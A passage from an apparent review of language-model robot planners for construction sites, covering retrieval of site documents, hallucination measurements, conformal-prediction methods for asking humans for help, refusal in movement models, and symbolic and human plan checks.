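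In *SayComply*, Ginting, Kim and colleagues (2024) from Stanford University and FieldAI built a system that uses all of these except a full BIM, for which it substitutes floor plans and blueprints. They arranged the sources in three levels. The top level holds long documents such as inspection manuals. The middle level holds short instructions of the kind a site expert would give a newcomer. Every manual has at least one such instruction pointing to it. The bottom level holds current and past observations.

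The search first finds the two short instructions closest to the request, then selects the best match from the manuals they point to. A language model chooses observations from a list of titles, because cosine similarity works less well on numerical and historical data. The planner writes a sequence of tasks and a justification, but the robot carries out only the first task before the planner revisits the plan. The planner can also reply that a request breaks the rules.

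Ginting and colleagues state the aim of the search as

$$p(y\mid s,q,D^{R})\approx p(y\mid s,q,D),\qquad |D^{R}|\le L$$

Here $y$ means that the plan complies with the rules, $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $q$ is the request, $D$ is the whole document collection, $D^R$ is the retrieved part and $L$ is the most text the model can take in. The planner should be about as likely to comply with the retrieved passages as with the entire collection. This condition fails if the search misses the one page that bans robots from the goods lift, and nothing in the prompt would show that the page is missing.

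SayComply was tested with 70 requests and a collection of 62 manuals, instructions and files, both in a detailed simulation of FieldAI's office and on a four-legged robot in the office itself. It outperformed standard RAG. The scores covered compliance, completion and whether the search found the right material, but did not include hallucinations. A plan can comply with every manual and still send the robot to a fire extinguisher that somebody has taken away. The tests also took place in an office, which changes much less than a building site.

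In *RAGLRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply retrieval to a robot that operates power switchgear, a task closer to heavy industry. Their language model receives passages from operation manuals, safety protocols and records of past missions, then selects and orders actions from a fixed library. They report high task success in real power-maintenance scenarios. Retrieval may explain only part of that success, because the fixed library already prevents the planner from commanding an action the robot doesn't have. High task success also doesn't show how often the planner relied on an invented fact.

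### Good results with nothing to compare them with

The painting planner that Naderi and colleagues tested made up positions because its input contained none. In *Framework for LLM-Enabled Construction Robot Task Planning*, Kim, Ghimire and Huang (2025) supplied the positions from a BIM. They marked nine painting locations in the living room of a two-bedroom flat, each with coordinates, a place in the sequence and a number of strokes. ChatGPT-4 received these details with the task description, the robot's list of skills and examples of correct replies. It then directed a simulated wheeled robot with a painting arm, one action at a time.

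The software put the selected files into the first prompt whole, without ranking passages, so this isn't RAG in the strict sense. Including whole files avoids failed searches and works well for nine locations. But the records of a whole tower block might not fit in a prompt, and even if they did, the planner would have to pick the relevant lines out of thousands.

The researchers ran the ordinary job ten times and a version with a superintendent's changes ten times. The superintendent told the robot to skip the first three locations and to halve its speed near a location with many workers. The robot completed all 20 runs. The changes created a simple conflict between sources, because the BIM file still listed the three locations. The planner followed the superintendent, as its written guidelines required.

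The 20 successes came after Kim and colleagues had fixed earlier mistakes on the same job. During development, ChatGPT-4's plans had the robot driving and painting at the same time, used the wrong command format and were written as if only one location needed paint. The researchers corrected these mistakes by numbering the actions, stating which ones couldn't overlap and adding examples. Even if the runs were independent, 20 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 14% at 95% confidence. The study didn't compare ChatGPT-4 with another planner or count hallucinations.

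The simulator also gave the robot the exact positions of objects and workers, so the robot would have known about a stack of plasterboard left at the fourth location without having to detect it. Replies took between 2 and more than 4 seconds for routine actions and usually more than 5 seconds for changes of plan. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 5 metres during a 5-second wait for a new plan.

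ARRC has the opposite strengths. Its arm handled real bottles, boxes and tools, though printed markers made them easy to locate. The collection it retrieved from held movement patterns, task templates and safety advice. Eight of ten plans were valid, and the arm picked up and placed the object in those eight trials. The results summary reports 100% pick-and-place success, which contradicts the two failures listed above it.

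Vorobiov and colleagues conclude that retrieval made the plans more reliable than those from a language model alone. They report no trials without retrieval, so the experiment can't support that conclusion. With two failures in ten trials, a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97% would fit the data. They link the failures to problems such as missed detections, yet their results record a successful detection in every trial. They also didn't measure hallucination.

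### Similar photographs work better than regulations

*Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models* (Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that the robot studies lack, although it did not involve a robot. The researchers asked GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, to find hazards in 260 construction photographs containing 421 known hazards.

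A reported hazard counted as a hallucination if it was wrong and the picture showed none of the signs that such a hazard requires. For example, a fall hazard reported in a picture with no height to fall from would count. If the relevant sign was visible but the scene was safe overall, the report counted as an ordinary error. The hallucination rate is the share of all reported hazards that were hallucinations.

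They tried nine versions of the system on the same photographs, including these:

| What the model received or did | Hallucination rate | Real hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| A general question about hazards | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| Structured instructions | 34.2% | 70.3% |
| Regulations retrieved first | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| A second pass to check the first answer | 18.5% | 70.6% |
| A checklist of visible conditions | 8.1% | 86.1% |
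| Five similar photographs' annotations | 4.3% | 89.8% |
| The annotations and the checklist | 1.0% | 89.9% |
| Both, then regulations and a written report | 6.1% | 89.6% |

The kind of material retrieved made a large difference. Retrieving regulations first was even less effective than having the model check its own answer. A regulation states when an edge needs a guardrail, but it doesn't help a model see whether the edge in the picture has one. The annotations of similar photographs, drawn from a collection of 1,040, describe what a real hazard of that type looks like.

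Retrieving correct regulations can also lead a model to report hazards that aren't there, even after it has identified the hazards in a picture. The hallucination rate was 1.0% when the model first identified the hazards. The system then retrieved rules for those hazards and wrote a report, and the rate rose to 6.1% because a few reports mentioned further hazards that the picture didn't support.

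The full system also cut the rate with other models, from 44.9% to 4.8% with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 62.3% to 11.2% with the small open model LLaVA-1.6. The gain may depend more on the photographs. No site or project had pictures in both sets, but both sets came from the same three public collections, so the system might find fewer close matches for a mine or a site with unusual equipment.

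The checklist is also a poor fit for a robot choosing a route. It confirms a hazard only when the picture shows unsafe behaviour, an unsafe physical condition and an organisational failure together. It could miss an unguarded slab edge that a delivery robot would need to avoid, because with nobody nearby there may be no unsafe behaviour in the picture. The full system takes 3.6 seconds per picture on average, so it is better for inspections than for stopping a machine.

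### Missing, mismatched and ignored passages

Even in the full system, for 43 of the 421 hazards, none of the five retrieved photographs showed the same kind of hazard. The hallucination rate was 26.3% in those cases and 3.8% in the rest. Electrocution was a particular problem, with 49 examples in the test but only 13 in the reference collection. Retrieval is therefore weakest for rare situations, where it would be most useful.

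Orooje and colleagues blame the remaining hallucinations mainly on failed searches, but their figures only partly support this. If reported hazards were spread in the same proportions as real ones, more than half of the remaining hallucinations came from cases where the search had succeeded. Rare hazards may also be harder to recognise whatever the system retrieves, so the search may not explain the whole gap between 26.3% and 3.8%.

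Retrieving more passages can also cause errors. The search found a relevant match for 68.5% of hazards when it retrieved one photograph and for 97.1% when it retrieved 20. But the hallucination rate fell only from 8.9% with one photograph to 6.1% with five, then rose to 8.0% with 20. The model was reporting details from the retrieved annotations as if they were in the new picture, which accounted for 33% of the remaining false reports with five photographs and 52% with 20. A delivery robot could make the same mistake if it retrieved a log from last week that recorded a clear ramp and assumed the ramp was clear today.

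A search can also find a genuine rule that doesn't apply. In the hazard study, 8.6% of the retrieved regulations were irrelevant to the hazard, and 1.7% came from the wrong jurisdiction. The most common mistake was retrieving a rule from the right area of safety that didn't address the particular arrangement in the picture. If the description of the scene is wrong, even a perfect search returns the wrong rule. In Naderi and colleagues' inspection test, for example, a water container was mislabelled as a paint can, which led to a real rule about storing liquids.

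Ginting and colleagues also point out that manuals are written for people. An instruction to hold the handrail on the stairs is useless to a robot with no hand, and "take care near the edge" doesn't specify a distance for a planner to use.

Finally, the model may receive the right passage and still act against it. HEAL's planners kept using objects that a corrective message had just listed as absent. Small failure rates at each step compound. If the collection holds the current record 95% of the time, the search finds it 90% of those times, and the planner then follows it 95% of the time, the planner follows the current record in only 81% of plans.

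### Retrieving a rule when the robot is about to break it

Text similarity is a crude way to choose safety rules, because danger often depends on what the robot will do next. A person behind an excavator is in little danger from its tracks until the machine reverses. A search based on a description of the whole scene may return rules about trenches, cables and dust but miss the one about reversing.

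Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, replace the text search with a trigger. Their software keeps a graph of objects, states and relations, such as a dusty plate on a worktop. At each step, the planner gives both its next action and the action it intends after that. For hazards that depend on an action, the trigger is

$$h(b,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if some rule } r \text{ has } r(b,a)=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

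where $b$ is the recorded state and $a$ the intended action. A rule about clean surfaces stays out of the prompt while the dusty plate sits unused, and enters it when the robot intends to put food on the plate.

Other rules depend only on the state and stay active until the robot has dealt with a problem such as a tap left running. On a building site, such a rule could stay active until the robot closed the safety gate at the edge of the third floor.

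The researchers tested the method on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks with hidden risks. A safe success meant that the robot finished the task and dealt with every risk. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model:

| Version | Task completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 69.3% | 18.4% |
| General safety tips at every step | 57.6% | 30.2% |
| Rules found by text similarity | 62.0% | 24.0% |
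| Triggered rules alone | 71.3% | 28.1% |
| Triggered examples from past tasks alone | 68.0% | 21.3% |
| Full system with triggers | 71.3% | 48.7% |

The full system was about twice as likely to finish safely when it retrieved rules using triggers as when it used text similarity. With text similarity, the robot also completed fewer tasks than it did with no memory, apparently because irrelevant rules interfered with planning. The comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage of triggers, because the text search used a description of the whole scene as its query, and a query that included the intended action might have done better.

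The correct rules alone achieved only 28.1%. The full system adds short instructions, drawn from earlier successes and failures, on how and when to remove a hazard. Before practising, the system tended to fix problems too early, for instance by turning off a tap before the robot had filled the cup. In a separate test, 60 practice tasks raised safe success from 20.0% to 42.2%.

Even the best version with this small model failed to complete about half the tasks safely. With GPT-4o, 66.2% of tasks were completed safely. The rules covered only about 80% of the benchmark's risks, so the system would have missed some even if every rule had triggered correctly. The simulator also supplied a list of the real objects, which kept invented ones out of the graph. A building site has no such list, and if the software fails to record the person behind the excavator, the rule about reversing won't trigger.

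### Keeping the site record current

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents*, measured what happens when a robot's record of its surroundings is out of date. They used 17 tasks from IS-Bench but gave the robot a single camera, so it had to remember hazards it could no longer see. In one task, it had to avoid pouring water onto a plant beside a power strip it had seen earlier. GPT-4o planned the robot's actions and, in a separate prompt, used the record to predict the risks of each action.

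The robot completed 59% of tasks safely when it had an up-to-date graph of objects and their relations. This fell to 38% when the software stopped updating the relations after the robot's own actions. A site log that lists the right pallets in yesterday's locations has a similar problem.

The form of the record mattered as well. A searchable text version of past images (ordinary RAG) also reached 38%. A plain list of objects reached 17% and giving the model every past image reached 13%, both worse than the 21% reached with no such memory. Small differences mean little with only 17 tasks, but the results suggest caution about giving a planner the whole site archive.

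Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real robot arm, with four staged tasks and ten runs of each. The robot with the graph finished safely in all 40 runs, while a basic planner did so in two. The scenes had few objects, and the researchers chose hazards the robot had already seen. They acknowledge that the system can't infer a hazard that has never appeared in its images, so it would miss the live cable behind the plaster.

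### Why a correct document can't make a movement feasible

Retrieval changes the planner's input but not how the robot turns a plan into movement. It can prevent an infeasible action caused by a missing number, such as the 900 kg load, if the planner uses the number correctly.

A VLA may not accept documents as input, and one that did could still generate an impossible motion. Soh and Lim's proof about collisions between two safe routes assumes that the model has the true state of the world, so a better site record would not remove those collisions. Vorobiov and colleagues acknowledge that ARRC's planner can still produce physically infeasible actions. Their software therefore checks each plan after the model generates it and caps the arm's speed at 150 millimetres per second. Putting the same cap in a retrieved passage would make faster commands less likely but would not prevent them.

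Documents also lack measurements that a movement depends on, such as the robot's current position. Suppose the BIM gives a doorway's width as 900 mm, the manual gives the loaded robot's width as 850 mm, and both figures are correct. The robot fits, with 25 mm to spare on each side. But if its wheels slip on wet concrete and it drifts 30 mm to the left, it hits the frame.

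## Can a robot recognise its own uncertainty and ask for help?

Some facts about a site aren't written down, but someone on the crew knows them. If the log doesn't mention the east hoist, the delivery robot could ask the supervisor whether the hoist is still there. Knowing when to ask is difficult, and planners seldom ask unprompted. Yeke and colleagues tested six vision-language models on pictures in which several objects fitted the instruction, and the models asked or declined in only 2.6% of cases.

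KnowNo, the method that Naderi and colleagues cite as a remedy for hallucination, uses a statistical rule to decide when a robot should ask for help. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate several possible next steps, then used conformal prediction to decide which to keep. In tests with a physical robot in an office kitchen, asking for help raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%, but the robot needed help in 67% of the tasks.

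### How KnowNo turns ratings into a question

KnowNo turns the choice of next step into a multiple-choice question. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's rating. This avoids rating each step by the probability of its whole text, which tends to be lower for longer sentences just because they contain more words.

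These ratings can be badly wrong, so engineers first compare them with known answers. They collect a calibration set of $N$ cases, each with an instruction, a description of the scene and a list of options, and a person marks the correct option. The score of case $i$ is

$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

where $f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the rating that the model gave to the correct option $y_i$. A score near 0 means that the model strongly favoured the right answer, and a score near 1 means that it almost ruled it out. The engineers sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

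$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of errors they will allow and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $\hat{q}$. On the job, the software keeps every option with a rating of at least $1-\hat{q}$. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 100 calibration cases and a 10% error allowance, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, because $101 \times 0.9 = 90.9$, which rounds up to 91. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps options rated at least $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. If the planner rates the goods lift 0.55, the east hoist 0.30, leaving the blocks at the gate 0.10, and "not listed" 0.05, only the lift and the hoist remain, so the robot asks which to use.

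The rule works because, if the new delivery comes from the same mix of situations as the 100 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. The score therefore has a 91 in 101 chance, or about 90.1%, of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the correct option stays on the list. This holds however poor the model's ratings are. A worse model gives correct answers lower ratings in the calibration set, which raises the threshold and makes the robot ask for help more often.

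### What the 90% leaves out

The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets. For any one set of 100 cases, there is about a 1% chance that the true figure is below 82%. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by using 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the target would hold for 99% of calibration sets.

One wrong plan in ten is far too many when a robot works near people, but a stricter target needs much more data. With 100 cases and an allowed error rate of 0.1%, the formula sets the cutoff at the 101st smallest of 100 scores, which does not exist. The software must then keep every option, and the robot must ask for help every time. An allowed error rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 cases, and a rate of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999.

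In the remaining errors, the planner can also be highly confident in the wrong option. If it rates the dismantled hoist 0.85 and the lift 0.10, only the hoist passes the 0.2 cut-off, and the robot drives there without asking for help. The guarantee limits how often such errors occur across all deliveries, but not how much harm each one causes.

A job with several steps needs a different calibration, because even rare errors add up over the steps. KnowNo treats the whole job as one calibration case and scores it by its worst step, where the correct option got its lowest rating. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later method that also fine-tunes the language model, uses the same score. However, one difficult step in a job can lower the cut-off for all the others, which probably makes the robot ask more questions.

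### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo mainly with PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023. In one physical test, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, but the planner had been told only some of them. In the kitchen test, a wheeled robot with an arm was told, for example, to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of rating until their combined rating passes a chosen level. The researchers adjusted that level so that both methods would produce equally good plans.

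| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | None |

KnowNo met its target for plans in both tests and asked for help less often than Simple Set, but the arm still needed help at least once in 92% of the toy-food runs. The researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less often.

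The gap between plans and completed tasks matters more for infeasible actions. In the kitchen, about one correct plan in eight failed when the robot tried it. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the robot can execute the chosen action and that the text given to the model fully describes the scene. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a gripper that can't reach the bowl, or a person missing from that text.

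They also tried GPT-3.5, which had an odd bias towards options D and E. It still produced correct plans 87% of the time but needed help in 86% of tasks, as the theory predicts for a model with poor ratings.

### Removing impossible options before asking

Many of these questions are unnecessary because one of the options is impossible. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, multiply the model's rating of each option by an estimate of whether the action is possible and safe:

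$$p(y) = p^*(y)\,a(y)$$

Here $p^*$ is the original rating and $a$ is the feasibility estimate. The simplest version sets $a$ to 1 if every object in the option is on the scene list and to 0 otherwise. A second version uses an image model's confidence that the objects are there. A third asks the language model whether the action is "possible and safe" and uses the probability it assigns to "True".

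If the hoist isn't on the scene list, its rating falls from 0.30 to 0. With the same cut-off of 0.2, only the lift remains, and the robot proceeds without asking for help. But if the list is outdated and includes the hoist but not the lift, checking against it removes the correct option, and the robot goes to the wrong place without asking.

In tests using GPT-4, LAP reduced the share of tasks needing help compared with KnowNo's ratings. The share fell from 30.1% to 8.9% in the simulated block-moving tasks, at a success rate of 60%, and from 63% to 42% in the physical kitchen tasks, at a success rate of 70%. These reductions are large, but a contractor is unlikely to accept a robot that fails three tasks in ten.

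The physical test was also easier than it sounds. The robot had no arm, so it drove to within a metre of the object and a person put the object in its basket. In most trials, the robot received a correct list of the objects in front of it. In 20 further scenarios, a vision-language model wrote the list. It invented objects in four, and the image-based check helped screen these out.

A later version, *LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2025), combines the model's confidence with information about the scene and general knowledge. It does this using Bayesian inference, which updates a probability as evidence comes in. Mullen and Manocha report that LBAP needed over 33% less help at a 70% success rate in the real-world tests, the same headline figure as for LAP.

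These systems all choose between steps written in words. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction closer to the robot's movement. The software samples several actions, predicts and describes what each would do, and has a vision-language model judge them. If more than one remains plausible, the robot can ask the user about the whole set. This could help an excavator choose between passing a manhole on the left and on the right, but it couldn't produce a safe path if every sampled path hit the concrete.

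### Teaching movement models to decline

A VLA that outputs only movements can't ask a question, and its failures can look like refusals. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight VLAs on 1,413 simulated tabletop tasks with instructions that contradicted themselves, named absent objects, described the scene wrongly or required something physically impossible. It compared each run with one in which the same model received a valid instruction in the same scene.

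The robots often did the original task even when the instruction was faulty. π0.5 completed it in 94.5% of runs with valid instructions and 77.2% with faulty ones. OpenVLA's rate fell much further, from 78.7% to 22.5%, but most of that drop didn't come from the robot stopping. In runs where it succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the faulty one, its arm still moved about 69% as far towards the original object, on average, and its movements were only 37% smaller. Anyone within reach of the arm would be in nearly as much danger as if the robot had accepted the instruction.

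Telling the models to check the instruction first helped little. For π0-FAST, it cut completion of the original task under faulty instructions by 20.8 percentage points, but it also cut success on valid tasks by 38.8 points. None of the eight models changed in the intended direction on all four measures of movement. A similar prompt worked far better on the planners that Yeke and colleagues tested, but those models answer in words, so they can already decline. Most VLAs have been trained only on demonstrations in which the right response is to move.

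Developers can add training examples in which the correct action is to stay still. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a model that grasped unrelated objects and knocked over obstacles when the instruction didn't match the scene. Its developers paired existing recordings with instructions that named absent objects, and labelled staying still as the correct action. Adding these 240 examples only partly fixed the problem.

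In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) built refusal into the model's design. A language model processes the scene and the instruction, then sends the movement model either a description of what to do or a "reject" signal, a row of zeros that stops the action. They trained it on over 14,000 faulty instructions. In tests on a real robot arm, they gave it a faulty instruction, such as lifting a watermelon that was absent or out of reach, and then a valid one. It completed the valid task in 80% of runs, compared with 8.3% for a separate movement model that used GPT-4o to screen instructions.

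Most of that difference probably has little to do with refusing. The valid instructions used odd wording, such as "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen" for lifting a watermelon. Even with no faulty instruction beforehand, the combination with GPT-4o succeeded in only 16.7% of runs, against 85% for RationalVLA. In simulation, a faulty instruction beforehand lowered success on the next task from 80.9% to 74.3% for RationalVLA, but only from 65.2% to 64.3% for the combination. GPT-4o may therefore have been at least as good as RationalVLA at screening out faulty instructions. RationalVLA did worst with instructions for movements that the arm couldn't make, which are the closest match to infeasible actions on a site.

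In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to answer false instructions with a clarification or an alternative instead of only refusing. They report that it detected false instructions 58.89% better than the baselines and responded successfully to 27.89% more of them. On a site, a robot that replies "There is no hoist on the east face. Shall I use the lift?" would be much more useful than one that stands still for no apparent reason.

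A robot can also refuse too soon. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests robots that search for objects that may not exist, and reports that just adding a "not found" action can make a robot give up early. A delivery robot that sees no pallet from the gate should probably look behind the parked lorry before it calls the supervisor. A model trained to decline faulty instructions judges the instruction rather than the robot's movements, so it can still respond to a sensible instruction with an impossible movement.

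### When the site no longer resembles the calibration set

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same mix of situations as the calibration cases. Suppose 20% of deliveries now involve a new layout, and the correct option stays on the list in only half of them. In the other 80% of deliveries, it still stays on the list 90% of the time. The overall figure drops to 82%, and nothing in the software would reveal the drop.

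Recalibrating is harder on a building site than in a kitchen. Ren and colleagues needed only about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, because they could generate as many as they liked. A robot that makes 20 deliveries a day would need 20 working days to collect 400 real cases. By then the crew may have put up two floors of walls, so the oldest cases would no longer match the building's layout. Cases from the same day also tend to share conditions, such as mud or a blocked ramp, so 400 deliveries provide less information than 400 independent examples.

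The correct option may also be missing from the list. Option E covers this case, and the guarantee counts it as the right answer when all four written steps are wrong. But E helps only if the planner rates it highly enough. If the planner rates E at 0.05, as in the block delivery, the robot offers the supervisor only the lift and the hoist. When the lift is also out of service, the robot should wait, and the supervisor must know enough to reject both options.

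A planner's uncertainty can also have different causes that call for different kinds of help. *Towards Reliable LLM-Based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* estimates separately how clear a task is and how familiar it is. If a robot is told to take the blocks "upstairs" and the order is unclear, it needs to ask the person who gave it. If the order is clear but the place is unfamiliar, someone may need to go and look. The familiarity estimate might also show the crew that the robot's calibration is out of date, though only if the estimate is reliable in new conditions.

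### What a question costs the crew

Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. This was reasonable in their tests, where the robot mostly asked what someone wanted. That person would know, for example, whether they meant the plastic bowl. On a site, the question will often be about a physical fact, such as whether the slab has hardened, and the supervisor may not know the answer either.

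A supervisor in the site office could check the robot's camera image to see whether a doorway is clear, but the image has the same blind spots as the robot. If a plasterer is kneeling behind a stack of boards, neither the robot nor the supervisor can see him. The supervisor would need another camera or a colleague near the doorway. The software should also accept "I don't know" as an answer, so that the robot doesn't proceed on the supervisor's guess.

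Frequent questions also tire people. Suppose ten robots each make six choices an hour and need help with 67% of them, as in the kitchen. The supervisor then receives about 40 questions an hour, which take 20 minutes to answer at 30 seconds each. If 5% of the answers are wrong, about another 3% of all choices go wrong.

Under that load, a supervisor may start to approve whatever the robot lists first. If the kitchen robot's supervisor had done this, and its top-rated option had always come first, only 62% of its plans would have been correct, the same as without help, and it would still have interrupted someone in two-thirds of its tasks. Reducing unnecessary questions, as LAP tries to do, is therefore partly a safety measure, because it leaves people more attention for the necessary ones.

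Noise and distraction cause other errors. Beside a rock drill, "fifteen" can sound like "fifty", and a worker may not hear the question, so the robot must never treat silence as a yes. A message on a tablet avoids the noise but makes the worker look down, perhaps in the path of another machine. The person with the best view is often the one for whom looking away is most dangerous, such as a signaller guiding a crane. These risks are plausible but unmeasured, since neither the KnowNo nor the LAP experiments involved a working crew.

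### When waiting is dangerous

A parked delivery robot can wait an hour for an answer, but an excavator holding a pipe over a trench can't safely wait that long. The wind may turn the pipe, the hydraulics may slowly lose pressure, and a pipelayer may walk underneath. A haul truck that stops just past a blind bend to wait for advice becomes an obstacle for the next vehicle.

Whether a robot should wait for help depends on how long the answer takes. Suppose, using made-up figures, that acting on the planner's best guess has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, and that each minute with the load in the air adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. Waiting five minutes for a correct answer then carries a 0.5% risk, but waiting 20 minutes carries a 2% risk, the same as guessing.

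The better solution is to ask earlier. KnowNo's multi-step version can ask a question before any step, even when the pipe is already in the air. For a lift, engineers could require the planner to settle the landing place, the route and who will be nearby before the machine takes the weight. This would remove questions about the supervisor's intentions during the lift, but not questions prompted by somebody entering the landing area halfway through.

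In those cases, the robot needs a fallback that the crew agreed on before the lift, such as holding the load for up to a minute and then lowering it onto a reserved patch of ground. Before lowering the load, the robot must check that the patch is still clear, because someone may have parked a van there since the crew chose it.

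## Can software checks reject a bad plan before it runs?

Software can reject a plan with a missing hoist or an overweight load even when the planner shows no sign of uncertainty. To do so, it needs a rule that the plan breaks and accurate data about the machine and the site.

Suppose the delivery robot's planner makes all three mistakes from the original example in one plan. The robot is to unload the blocks on the third floor, drive to the gate, load all 45 blocks and ride the east hoist up. A verifier could apply six checks, starting with the simplest:

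| Check | What it could find | Kind of error | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed commands | Nothing here, but it would reject an invented command such as "throw blocks" | Factual | The robot's command list |
| Required conditions | The east hoist is not in service | Factual | The current state of hoists, lifts and doors |
| Order of actions | The robot unloads before it has loaded | Logical | The robot's starting state and the effects of each action |
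| Load and reach | 45 blocks weigh 900 kg, and the limit is 500 kg | Physical | The weight of a block and the machine's limits |
| Collision | The loaded robot is wider than a doorway on its route | Physical | Measured positions of walls, equipment and people |
| Predicted outcome | The load slides off on a wet ramp, or the blocks end up on the wrong floor | Physical, or any error that leaves the job unfinished | The ramp's slope and grip, and the intended result |

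The first check needs no information about the site, but the others are only as reliable as the data they use. If the verifier uses Thursday's site log, the hoist passes, and the plan fails only the order and load checks.

Some wrong plans pass nearly every check. In Naderi and colleagues' painting test, one plan put stain on the wall instead of the plywood, and only a comparison with the right goal would have rejected it.

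### Checking conditions before each action

Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) combined the checks on conditions and order in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*. An engineer uses PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, to specify what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A language model translates the instruction into a PDDL goal, and a symbolic planner (conventional software) searches for a series of actions that reaches it.

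If the search fails, a language model proposes the next action. The symbolic planner then looks for steps that would make the action's conditions true. The robot goes ahead if the conditions already hold, or first carries out the steps the planner finds. A delivery robot told to unload while empty would first go and load some blocks.

The researchers compared a language model alone, the same model with the condition check, and the full system, which also tries to solve the whole task symbolically:

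| Test | Language model | Alone | With check | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 simulated household tasks | GPT-4o | 61.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 35.1% | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| 16 harder simulated tasks | GPT-4o | 31.2% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| 10 tasks on a four-legged robot | GPT-4o | 50% | 70% | 100% |

In the simulations with the check alone, 23% to 37% of the actions the language models proposed were invalid, and the symbolic planner repaired 53% to 80% of those. The check helped weak models much less. When the researchers repeated ten household tasks ten times each, the check raised GPT-4o's success rate from 60% to 94%, but raised that of Llama 3B, a very small model, only from 3% to 15%.

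The paper reports only one outcome per task for each system, which makes its physical results less certain. With the check, the robot completed five tasks that it had failed with the language model alone, but it failed three that it had completed without the check. The tasks involved items such as an apple, a bag and a traffic cone.

Byrd and colleagues argue that engineers lose nothing by adding the symbolic parts, since they still have a working language model even if the rules are incomplete. That is true only if the rules they write are correct. A rule that every third-floor delivery must use the hoist would block the sound plan that uses the lift. Automatic repair also makes the robot do things that nobody ordered. If unloading requires an open gate at the slab edge, the software may add a step to open it, so a site would need another rule about who can be near the edge and when the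 gate must close.

### A person corrects the task graph

*A Human-in-the-Loop DAG Refinement Framework*, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, describes a University of Tokyo system in which a person checks the plan. A language model receives an instruction, the names and positions of objects, a list of what each robot can do, and some examples. It turns the instruction into a directed acyclic graph (DAG), where each point is a task and each arrow means that one task must finish before another starts. The arrows never form a loop.

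The operator sees the graph on a screen, with the first tasks in red, the middle ones in orange and the last in purple. A panel beside each task lists its steps, the type of robot and the objects involved. If the order is wrong, the operator types a correction and the model redraws the graph. The robots receive the plan only after the operator confirms it.

The researchers chose 12 cases with errors in the order of tasks and allowed up to three rounds of correction. The operator got a correct graph in all 12 cases with both models tested. Llama 3.1 8B needed 17 rounds in total (an average of 1.42) and GPT-4.1 needed 14 (an average of 1.17). With only 12 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22% at 95% confidence. Every case also contained a known error, so the test measured how easily a person can get a mistake fixed. It did not measure whether an operator would spot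 one mistake among forty correct graphs at the end of a shift.

A second test, in a simulator, shows that a task graph can be correctly ordered and still leave out a needed task. The operator told a dump truck to inspect a puddle, and the model produced a single task, to drive there. The operator approved the plan. About 60 seconds after giving the command, the operator was watching the truck move and saw that it was about to drive through the puddle. The operator typed an instruction to avoid the puddle, and the model added an avoidance task and made the inspection depend on it.

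Byrd and colleagues' check would also have missed the puddle unless an engineer had written a condition for it. The person in the Tokyo system could recognise a danger that no rule covered, but people get tired, and software can check every action. Wang and colleagues leave operator mistakes and lost communication to future work, though both would be routine on a site with ten robots.

### Using the language model only to estimate danger

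In *Digital Twin-Guided Robot Path Planning* (Amani and Akhavian, 2025), conventional path-planning software finds the route around obstacles taken from a building information model (BIM). The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, does no planning. It receives a message such as "The work zone is busy today" and gives each obstacle a danger score from 0 to 1.

The software treats the score $\hat p$ as the result of $N$ imaginary trials and combines it with a neutral starting estimate:

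$$m = \frac{1+N\hat p}{2+N}$$

With $N=5$, a score of 1 becomes 0.86 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.21. However extreme the score, the estimate never quite reaches 0 or 1. It then sets the strength $\lambda_i$ of a penalty around obstacle $i$. At a point whose distance from the obstacle is $D_i$, the total penalty is

$$F=\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-D_i}$$

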